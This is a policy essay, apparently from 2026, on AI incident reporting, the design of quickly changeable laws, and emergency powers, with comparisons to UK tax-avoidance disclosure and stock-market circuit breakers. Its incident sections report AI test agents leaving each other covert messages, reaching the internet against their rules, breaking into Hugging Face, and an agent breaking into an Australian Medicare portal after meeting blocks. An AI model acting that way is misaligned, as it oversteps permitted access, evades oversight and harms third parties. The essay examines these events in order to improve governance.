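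The commitment also needs a rule for the period when it is unclear whether the trigger has been crossed. Treating it as crossed until someone rules that out gives the developer a reason to produce evidence quickly, whereas requiring proof that it was crossed lets the developer gain by waiting. The first rule is safer when the automatic step causes little disruption, but it would be hard to defend if every doubtful result shut down a service that hospitals depended on. Under either rule, it helps to set a deadline, such as seven days, after which the named outsider decides on whatever evidence is available.

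### Most alarms will be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when real jumps are rare. Suppose an institution evaluates 100 models or updates a year, and five of these involve a real jump. Its test catches 90% of real jumps and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

- Real jumps flagged: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- Ordinary updates flagged: 95 × 0.1 = 9.5
- Total alarms: 14, of which 32% are real

The test also misses a real jump about once every two years. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common jumps are. If one evaluation in 100 involved a jump, 8% of alarms would be real, and if 20 in 100 did, 69% would be. Staff who learn to ignore alarms during a year with few jumps may therefore be wrong to ignore them the next year.

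If a full response costs £1 million, responding to every alarm would cost £14 million a year, most of it wasted. The institution could instead spend £50,000 on a second test after each alarm. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, about five alarms a year would remain, of which about 81% would be real. The total cost, including the retests, would fall to £5.7 million a year.

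But the second test also wrongly clears 0.45 real jumps a year. Since it saves £8.3 million, it is worth relying on only if missing a jump costs less than about £18 million. A large hospital group could easily lose more than that. The two tests may also share a fault, especially if they use the same software to run the model, which would make the retest less useful than calculated.

The institution can avoid most of this dilemma by responding in stages. After one alarm, the person on duty pauses the test or restricts access, preserves the logs, warns anyone who may be at risk and orders a retest. If the retest confirms the result, a named official starts the main safeguard. If it doesn't, the institution lifts the restrictions but watches more closely for a few weeks in case the retest missed a real jump. Evidence of real damage justifies going straight to the full plan.

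Alarms are especially hard to interpret during a hacking test because the agents are supposed to attack things. This may partly explain the decision of 27 June. It is also a reason to base the trigger on where an agent acts, since a test agent should not act outside its permitted area, however aggressive its task.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

A developer's warning helps other institutions only if it reaches them, and reporting laws are meant to ensure that someone outside the company is told. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act built on California's SB 53, and the EU's AI Act imposes its own duties.

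| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | an office in the Department of Financial Services | the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
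| Power to act | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Commission can demand information, test models, order their restriction or withdrawal, and impose fines |

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, specifies how many days count as "undue delay". Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The EU also has the strongest powers of the three, including the power to restrict a model. However, its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so it is debatable whether they cover an internal prototype.

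California's deadline matters less than its definition of what developers must report. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic harm. They must report loss of control only if it causes death or injury. An analysis for the California Assembly puts the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill originally covered more incidents, but amendments limited some categories to those that actually result in harm, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

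KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running in July. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". The first sign of a capability jump will often be a failure that injures nobody, so a law limited to injuries gives little early warning.

The first recipient may also not pass the information on. The statute, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts incident reports from public-records requests. It allows officials to share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but doesn't list hospitals or foreign governments. From 2027, the office must also produce a yearly summary without names, which will be useful for statistics but will come much too late to warn anyone.

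SB 53 has one reporting channel that doesn't depend on an incident. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. At OpenAI, 73 days passed between the first failed attempt to get around a block, on 8 May, and the company's warning to Hugging Face, so the events could have fallen between two summaries.

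### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to separate what people at the company knew from what they passed on.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents are leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules | an internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads back to agents in a hacking test that are misusing a shared service | on-call responders |
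| 5 July | Someone or something has administrator-level control of that service | incident responders, who take it offline |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | nobody at OpenAI, as far as its report records |
| 16 July | Hugging Face has suffered an attack | the public |
| 19 July | A new alert points to unexpected behaviour by agents | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents probably carried out the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
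| 21 July | OpenAI's models were involved | the public |

An OpenAI team saw the two most important signs 46 days before the breach began, but the company was slow to understand them because the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its importance, even in early July. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

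Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly informed Hugging Face, on 20 July, and the public a day later. But it discovered its link to the attack partly by luck. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

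OpenAI did promptly report the flaw the agents had used in the shared service's software. It told the software's maker on 6 July, a day after finding the damage to the service. People who find security flaws have long reported them to the software's maker, but there was no established custom for whom to tell when a company's agents ignore their limits, and SB 53 did not create one.

A broader reporting duty could have brought the matter to a regulator before the breach, depending on the deadline. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. California's 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. A regulator might not have understood the report any better than OpenAI's own responders did, and a California regulator would have had no power under SB 53 to stop the tests.

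*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, in The Next Web, reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed similar breakouts, none of which triggered the state's law. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 other cyber incidents involving the company's agents, according to Grande (2026) in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*. The allegation is unproven, but if it is even roughly right, the public learned of only a small share of the incidents through voluntary disclosure.

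OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to a proposal quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would have helped, because when OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on records of the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI's staff already had several alerts before the breach, so the law would also need to require developers to tell someone.

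### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. After running into blocks, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health scheme. It reached non-public files, though neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it accessed patient records.

The access took place on 18 June in the United States, which was 19 June in Canberra. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* says that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia on 10 September, which was the often-quoted 84 days after the access, or 83 using Australian dates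 throughout.

OpenAI took about 54 of those days to discover what its agent had done, and found the case only in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then took another 30 days to give notice, which it said it had spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The reporting laws start counting at discovery, so they could have shortened only this second period. If they had covered the incident and started counting on 11 August, the total delay would have been 69 days under California's limit, 59 under the EU code's five-day limit and 57 under New York's. OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to shorten the first 54 days.

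A deadline that runs from discovery also invites argument about what counts as discovery. A company can claim it has only a suspicion until its investigation ends. A better rule would require a short first notice as soon as a company has a reasonable suspicion, with corrections later. SB 53 already allows amended reports.

The notice was then delayed on the Australian side. OpenAI had e-mailed a mailbox for public tip-offs at 2:42 a.m., and staff did not see the message until a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability after a weekend, on 15 September, and told the national signals agency the same day. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the e-mail. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. His minister Katy Gallagher admitted that the agency could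 manage the inbox better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The inbox also attracted hoaxes, so staff had reason to expect false alarms.

An institution can speed up its own handling of warnings without any new law. It can give AI developers and software vendors a phone number that someone answers at night, and decide which kinds of message must reach the head of the organisation within an hour. It can also send itself a realistic test report in the middle of the night and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

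OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misbehaving models on 16 September, six days after the e-mail. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", with a first public notice as soon as possible. Details of an open vulnerability help attackers, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay a private warning to the owner of the affected system, who needs it most urgently.

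### Would ordinary security have been enough?

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, published in the legal magazine Lawfare, Satya Thallam (2026) argues that the recent testing failures at AI companies came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards several years old would have prevented. He doubts that the failures had much to do with remarkable models, and suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime.

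Some of OpenAI's own evidence supports him. Many research tasks shared a credential, which responders removed from new work only after the damage of early July. The company's lessons include giving each user as little access as possible and separating systems from one another, both long-standing security advice. But the agents also found previously unknown flaws, so quickly patching known ones would not have been enough to stop them. Strict separation also limits the damage from unknown flaws, but it might not have held against agents that kept searching for weeks and shared what they found.

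Thallam's explanation is also compatible with a threshold effect. A badly secured test environment may do no harm for years, until a model can get out of it. If so, developers should have had ordinary security in place anyway, but its absence became dangerous only when the models improved.

Any federal regime would have to choose its reporting threshold carefully, because officials will face the same false-alarm problem as the developers if every failed escape attempt is reportable. HackerOne's *Report Smarter, Not Harder*, a comment on proposed American rules for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, recommends using the severity scores that the US cybersecurity agency already has. Such scores could also determine how quickly developers report, with low-scoring incidents listed in a monthly report and high-scoring ones phoned in the same day.

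Those proposed rules exempt security tests that a company has asked for. SB 53's exemption, as KQED describes it, depends instead on why the developer runs the evaluation, so it covered an attack on a company that had not consented. A federal law could exempt evaluations only while they stay within systems whose owners have consented. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to report both the Hugging Face breach and the Medicare access, even though neither injured anyone.

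## Writing rules that can be changed quickly

An early warning about a hack achieves little if the rule that permits it takes years to change. Schneier notes that people update their phones and computers all the time, and he wants laws to be "similarly patchable". He leaves the design to others. Patching a law requires someone to find the fault, a duty to disclose it, an authority that can change the rule, and a check on that authority. British tax law and American stock markets have had versions of these for decades, so their records give some idea of what patchable laws would involve.

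### Making promoters disclose their schemes

Since 2004, the UK's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules have required firms that sell tax avoidance schemes to disclose them to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). A firm must explain how a scheme works within five days of first marketing it. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which the firm passes on to its clients, who enter it on their tax returns. HMRC can then find both the loophole and the people using it. The deadline is set by the first offer of the scheme, which usually comes before the government has lost any money, whereas reporting under California's AI law is mostly triggered by someone getting hurt.

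Promoters of tax avoidance schemes have to disclose only those that match a "hallmark", a description of features typical of avoidance. One test is whether a promoter could charge a premium fee for the scheme. HMRC's guidance page *AHP3400* warns that some avoidance correctly goes undisclosed because it fits no hallmark.

HMRC's *Section 7* (2020), a review of disclosures, counts 2,468 numbered schemes in the first fifteen tax years.

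| Tax years | Schemes numbered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 and 2005–06 | 1,110 | 555 |
| 2006–07 to 2009–10 | 930 | about 230 |
| 2010–11 to 2013–14 | 362 | about 90 |
| 2014–15 to 2018–19 | 66 | 13 |

In a 2021 essay, Schneier claimed that the American tax authority could not deal with dozens of newly discovered loopholes. In the first two years of Britain's disclosure rules for tax avoidance schemes (DOTAS), HMRC gave reference numbers to about 46 schemes a month, so an authority with an intake system can at least register that many. Stopping them is harder. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance*, written when promoters were disclosing over 100 new schemes a year, found that DOTAS had reduced the opportunities for avoidance. But it found little evidence that HMRC was stopping promoters from selling contrived schemes to large numbers of people, even though HMRC believed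 that most of these schemes would fail in court.

HMRC's counts show the year each scheme was disclosed, but not when it stopped working. Disguised remuneration, in which workers receive their pay as loans that nobody intends to repay, gives a rough idea of how long that can take. Promoters disclosed 14 such schemes in 2004–05, the first year of DOTAS. Parliament legislated against them in 2011, and promoters disclosed another 26 in 2011–12, more than in any other year. In 2017 Parliament passed the loan charge, a tax on loans still outstanding in April 2019, about 14 years after the first disclosures. HMRC had known about this type of scheme almost from the start, so faster disclosure would hardly have shortened the delay.

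HMRC also estimates that promoters disclosed only about 113 of the roughly 250 schemes the loan charge covers. They disclosed none after 2014, when HMRC gained the power to demand disputed tax before a court had decided the case. One of the three conditions for such a demand was that the scheme fell under DOTAS, and HMRC believes this link explains the fall in disclosures. Total annual disclosures had already dropped from 77 to 38 before the change, so the link can't be the whole explanation. Yet the number of people HMRC identified in avoidance schemes stayed between 23,000 and 25,000 a year from 2013–14 to 2016–17, according to its *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)*.

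A legislator who wants to learn about hacks should therefore be careful about what other consequences disclosure has. If disclosing a scheme brings its users an immediate bill, a promoter who stays silent has a better product to sell. The penalty for silence then has to be large and likely, and for years it was neither. By April 2020 HMRC had taken six schemes to court for non-disclosure. It had won four of the cases, and two were undecided. One win forced a promoter, Hyrax Resourcing, to hand over the names of more than 1,000 users. Ross Martin's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK 2020-21* reports 14 wins by September 2022, and 19 schemes that HMRC had numbered on suspicion, without waiting for the promoter to disclose them.

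Since 18 March 2026, HMRC has been able to fine promoters for non-disclosure without first asking a tribunal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026). Even this fix to the disclosure system took well over a year. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025) dates the announcement to autumn 2024 and lists two later consultations, one lasting 12 weeks in spring 2025 and another on the draft bill.

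The same package includes "universal stop regulations", which are close to a legal patch. HMRC's commissioners could use them to name a type of scheme that nobody may promote, without waiting for the yearly Finance Act. The regulations stop the selling but leave the loophole in the law, so a company that finds it with its own AI system, and sells it to no one, could go on using it. HMRC expects the whole package to have a negligible effect on tax revenue.

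### A general rule for schemes nobody foresaw

In 2013 the UK added a general anti-abuse rule (GAAR), which lets HMRC cancel the tax advantage of an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The rule does not describe particular schemes, so it applies to new ones immediately. Before using the rule, HMRC must put the case to an advisory panel, whose opinions do not bind HMRC or the courts.

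The panel can accept tax arrangements that legislators would dislike. Pinsent Masons (2022), a law firm, describes a case about loans from closely held companies to their owners, which become taxable if they remain unpaid nine months after the end of the year. The panel agreed that the taxpayers had avoided this tax by exploiting a shortcoming in the law and defeating its purpose, but still found their actions reasonable. It had sided with HMRC in all twenty earlier published cases, according to *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour* (Stein, 2022). Closing a loophole like this one takes an ordinary amendment, however broad the general rule is.

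Those 21 opinions took about nine years. At that rate, the panel would need more than 40 years to consider 100 schemes. HMRC publishes the opinions because one opinion can help it against many users of the same scheme. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026), the most recent, covers gifts of shares to an employee trust. The arrangement therefore suits a few schemes with thousands of users. AI systems might instead produce thousands of schemes, each tailored to one user, and the panel would then need many more members or a quicker procedure for simple cases.

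### Circuit breakers in the stock market

A stock market can fall too fast for officials to decide how to respond, so American exchanges set their responses in advance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some shares sold for one cent. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large companies, in those 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices steadied.

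The market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading in all shares after a large fall, were not triggered that day. The first required a 10% drop. It also could not operate after 2:30 p.m., so even a deeper fall would not have set it off.

A mechanism that acts within seconds can still take years to repair. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists a preliminary official account from 18 May, 12 days after the crash, and the full findings from 30 September. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the exchanges, did not approve new market-wide rules until 31 May 2012, 25 months after the crash. These rules measure the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close.

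| Fall | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | no halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | no halt |
| 20% | market closes for the day | market closes for the day |

Covid-19 provided the first real test. The index fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and each time the exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes. On 16 March this happened one second after the market opened, before most of the index's shares had begun to trade. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) says that all of the 9,000 or more listed securities stopped trading in good time, and that every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. It concludes that the halts calmed the market and did no harm.

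The group was made up of the exchanges and their industry body, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was judging its own system. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, reports more mixed results. Just after each reopening, prices became more volatile and trading more expensive, but people also bought more of the hardest-hit shares, and the study finds that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall. The evidence is limited because there were only four halts, all within ten days of the same crisis.

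The slowest step was a telephone call. The Chicago exchange that trades the index contracts did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement on the call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. While preparing a test in 2019, the exchanges had also discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the day after a full closure. They fixed this before it caused problems by agreeing on a common procedure in March 2020.

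A known threshold can also cause the panic it is meant to stop, if traders hurry to sell before the halt. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* reports that China introduced circuit breakers in 2016 and suspended them after four days, when critics blamed them for this "magnet effect". The Working Group found no such effect at 7%. On 11 March 2020, for example, the index fell by 6.07% but did not reach the threshold.

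### What AI lacks

A stock market circuit breaker depends on the S&P 500, a single number that everyone accepts. The index changes every second and measures what the halt should control. No measure of AI has all these properties. Test results arrive weeks apart and vary with the software around the model. Trading can resume after a halt, but nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. The exchanges also share rules that require them all to stop together, while AI developers have no such rules.

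Other features don't depend on a price and would carry over well: several levels of response, a halt that ends automatically, an open line between everyone who must act, and regular tests. The Working Group wants the main trading firms to take part in at least one test a year and attest that they did.

These features suit any institution that keeps a live count of something. For example, the law could require a tax authority to delay payments of a certain relief by 30 days if claims exceed three times the recent average. The authority would keep accepting claims while staff checked whether someone had found a hack. Honest claimants would also have to wait, but without such a rule, the authority might have to recover the money from thousands of people years later, as the UK's tax authority tried to do with disguised remuneration.

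Tax disclosure depends on a readable rulebook, since a scheme counts as avoidance only in relation to written rules. It also relies on promoters to report the schemes they sell. If AI systems let companies find loopholes for themselves, there may be no promoter to report them. The premium-fee test could fail too, because a company that finds a loophole with an ordinary software subscription pays no premium for it. DOTAS already requires users to disclose schemes in some circumstances, and extending that duty would be a sensible early fix.

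### Numbers that age

The first circuit breakers, introduced in 1988, were set to stop trading if the Dow fell by 250 points, which was then 12% of its value. By January 1997 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was less than 4%, and the exchanges raised the limit to 350. The circuit breakers first halted the market in October 1997, after a fall of only 4.54%. Falls of that size had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. The following April the exchanges switched to percentages, which do not need adjusting whenever the index rises.

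AI laws contain a similar number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Developers can count these operations, known as training compute, before the model is finished, but they are only an indirect measure of what it can do. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations when the threshold was chosen will need about an eighth of that three years later and fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware pushes unremarkable models above it. Reasoning models also do much of their computation while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count.

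The European Commission can change the number, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the state's law every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

A relative threshold, such as the ten models with the most training compute in the past year, would adjust automatically as training compute grows. But a developer starting to train a model would not know whether the law would apply to it. A numerical threshold that an agency recalculates every January using a published formula would be almost as current and much easier to plan for.

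### Choosing how a rule can change

A drafter can build flexibility into a law in several ways, which differ mainly in who does the changing.

| Drafting choice | How the rule changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome duty, such as "take reasonable care" | courts and officials apply the same words to new cases | people learn what the law allows only after a ruling |
| Detailed rule | the legislature amends it | it ages, and people can obey its letter while defeating its purpose |
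| Delegated power | an agency or minister issues regulations | courts may strike them down, and few legislators read them |
| Technical standard | an expert body revises it | it may arrive late, and industry supplies most of the experts |
| Review date | someone must report by a fixed day | the legislature can ignore the report |
| Sunset clause | the rule expires unless someone renews it | a useful rule may lapse, or renewal becomes a habit |

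Most laws need a combination of approaches. The UK's tax system uses detailed rules for ordinary cases, backed by an outcome duty, the General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR). Delegating to a standards body can also slow a law down, as happened with the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems.

An expiry date forces a decision only if renewing the rule takes more effort than signing a document. The circuit breaker rules of January 1997 were a one-year trial, so when they misfired in October, the exchanges had to revisit them within three months anyway. They made interim changes in January 1998 and adopted the percentages in April, less than six months after the misfire. The rules of 2012 were also a trial, but in March 2021 the Working Group was still recommending that they become permanent.

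In the United States, courts limit how far an agency can stretch an old law to cover a new technology. From 1984 until the Supreme Court ended the practice in June 2024, they followed *Chevron* deference, accepting an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), written a few months before the ruling, uses a case about "small electric motors" to show what would change. The Department of Energy had set efficiency standards for motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small. The court upheld the standards because the department's reading was reasonable. Now a court would ask which reading is best and treat the department's view only as an argument to consider.

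LawAI expected fewer and less ambitious regulations as a result, especially where agencies rely on old wording. The Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, for example, dates from 1938. Supporters of the change, such as Justice Neil Gorsuch, see it as a gain for individual freedom.

Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so expressly. A law could authorise the Department of Commerce to define "frontier model", and a court would then check only whether the definition stays within that authority. So the end of *Chevron* makes careful drafting more valuable, but it doesn't prevent laws that let agencies update rules quickly. It is most harmful when a jump in capability takes a form no legislator imagined, because Congress cannot expressly delegate a question it hasn't thought of.

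### Running AI over draft laws

A legislator, a campaign group or a newspaper could use an AI system to search a draft tax law for loopholes, as Schneier suggests, without relying on the government. In Easy Prey's podcast interview *Technology Regulation is Outdated with Bruce Schneier*, he adds that AI systems could help legislators write more detailed laws, which the end of *Chevron* encourages. But more detail also gives hackers more places to look for loopholes, so searching the drafts first would matter more.

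Schneier's real-world example is a legislator in a Brazilian city who asked ChatGPT for a law on water meters, submitted the result unchanged, and revealed its source only after his colleagues had passed it. This shows that machine-written text can get through a legislature, but not that an AI system can find the faults in a bill. Schneier names no legislature that has tried using one for this.

HMRC could test this fairly cheaply by running a model on old versions of the tax law, as a tax authority could also do to track AI progress. It has descriptions of more than 2,000 schemes that promoters sold, which it could compare with the model's suggestions. For this purpose it should also count the worthless suggestions, because their number determines whether the method is practical. If a model flags 300 possible loopholes in a bill and a lawyer needs half a day to check each one, five lawyers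 will need six weeks. That is short enough for the UK's consultation on a draft Finance Bill, but too long for an amendment that appears two days before the vote, where a lobbyist would prefer to put a loophole.

Schneier concedes that publishing a loophole makes it part of the debate but doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Disguised remuneration shows how long that debate can last even when the tax authority knows the details and wants to act. If a loophole has powerful beneficiaries, publishing it may only show more people how to use it. Schneier also points out that AI systems can insert loopholes. A lobbyist could therefore use the same tool as the legislature to hide a loophole that the legislature's test is likely to miss.

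A legislature could limit the damage by copying how security researchers disclose software flaws. Its staff would run the test privately and give the bill's sponsor a fixed time, perhaps four weeks, to fix each fault. Before the final vote, they would publish every finding, along with the sponsor's reason for leaving any fault unfixed. They would also repeat the test after each amendment. Legislators could still pass the law with its faults, but there would be a public record that they had been told about them.

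### Certainty, capture and control

People need to know what the law allows before they act, and a rule that changes quickly makes this harder. *Finance Bill 2025-26*, an article in the British professional magazine Tax Adviser, warns that parts of the bill could deter advisers from giving legitimate advice in complex or evolving areas. The profession asked for practical examples in the guidance on one of the new powers. Examples help, as does applying each change only to future conduct. But some uncertainty is deliberate in a rule like the GAAR, because a precise boundary would show promoters exactly how far they could go. The 2022 opinion suggests that an outside panel can keep such a rule from covering everything the tax authority dislikes.

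Capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that bind it, is a greater danger when experts make the changes. The advisers to the circuit-breaker review came from firms such as BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley, and the review recommended keeping the rules as they were. Excluding such people would have removed most of the people who knew how the system worked. Outsiders could check the review's conclusion because academics had access to detailed trading records. Outsiders have no comparable records for AI, so an agency that lets developers help write its technical rules should insist on publishing the test results behind those rules.

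Delegated rules also reduce democratic control. Under the UK government's *Draft legislation FB25 universal stop regulations*, anyone who promotes a scheme named in the regulations commits a crime, so tax officials would in effect help to define an offence. HMRC's new fines also have a weaker check, since people can appeal to an "impartial officer" within its own legal group, whereas previously a tribunal had to approve the fine first. Defenders of delegated rules can reply that slow lawmaking favours the powerful. Schneier argues that hacks mostly benefit people who are already powerful, and they keep the money from each year of delay.

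He told Oberhaus that the answer must be both fast and inclusive. Consultation takes time, but it can also improve a proposal. An earlier version of the UK Government's package included a criminal offence for failing to disclose a scheme, which was missing from HMRC's list after the consultations. An authority could keep most of the speed by acting first and consulting afterwards. It would issue a narrow rule that expires after six months unless the legislature votes to keep it, and hold a 12-week consultation during that time.

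## Preparing emergency powers and limiting them

An emergency rule takes days to write, even if an authority can issue it before debating it. If an AI system is disabling hospital networks, officials who need to act within hours will have only the powers they already hold, and they will be tempted to stretch them. A government therefore has to decide beforehand which powers it wants and how to limit them.

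### Building capacity without deciding to use it

In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI make a detailed case for preparing to regulate AI without yet regulating it much. They start from four assumptions: AI systems may bring changes as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years; nobody knows what those systems will be able to do or how best to govern them; governments will have to oversee them at some point because they will have military uses; and building the capacity to oversee them takes years.

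Anyone who accepts all four claims has reason neither to restrict AI early nor to simply wait. Early rules often regulate the wrong thing. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. A government that waits for proof of danger, however, will have to recruit experts, set up secure testing and pass laws in a hurry. Passing laws quickly may be difficult in the US, where Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock think an unprepared government is also more likely to regulate harshly and badly once it becomes alarmed.

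They want governments to prepare in three ways. The first is to hire more experts than present rules require, including a reserve corps from private companies who could advise in an emergency. The second is to gather information. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one e-mail each every few months. The third is to create flexible legal authority, because fixed thresholds can quickly become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading system.

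The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on such measures, even if any one of them had a 95% chance of being wasted. That reasoning justifies nearly every measure equally, so it doesn't help an agency choose between them. They also treat money as the scarce resource, although their own account of hiring suggests that it is people.

Their list deliberately omits wider emergency powers because they fear that a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract. They concede that in a real emergency one might want the executive to take the same actions, such as cutting a company out of supply chains or forcing it to modify a model.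 So their plan could produce an agency that understands exactly what is going wrong but has no clear power to stop it.

### Which powers exist

Suppose an AI agent is copying itself between rented servers and attacking hospitals. Officials would first need the developer's logs. They would then have to order the developer to suspend the model, or a data centre to disconnect the machines running it. Cloud companies would have to find and close the accounts that hold the copies. The hospitals would need money for repairs long before the next budget.

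The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes American powers look stronger than they are. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to the online law journal Just Security, the government published neither the order nor its legal basis, which was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for anything that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but it is less clear that the law covers AI models that find faults in software.

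An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises a further doubt. Export rules cover the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, but a chatbot user receives answers, not the model. The letter required a licence for the models without identifying any controlled outputs. The essay adds that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release.

The order also applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because, as Tech Policy Press explains, it could not reliably screen users by nationality. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the order and kept serving every American, including criminals. It is also unclear whether export law would stop a company's American staff from running a model internally, as with the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

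Federal power to compel information is just as uncertain. The Biden administration based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The companies accepted the basic idea, but some conservatives disputed the legal basis. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

In the European Union, the AI Act gives the Commission clearer powers to question developers and restrict their models. But these powers concern models on the EU market, and the Commission cannot itself shut down a computer in the United States. The Commission also depends on what insiders are free to reveal. Winter and Bullock note that since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report breaches of the Act, but generally not those who report dangers that break no EU law.

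| Power | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compel information | doubtful at federal level; California and New York require some reports | exists for models on the EU market; doubtful for internal prototypes |
| Stop a model | plausible for foreign users; doubtful for domestic and internal use | exists for models on the EU market, backed by fines |
| Stop a data centre | no specific federal AI power; some governors might seize one under state emergency laws | missing from the AI Act; depends on each country's emergency laws |
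| Direct cloud providers | exists for some foreign customers under export rules; doubtful for domestic ones | missing from the AI Act |
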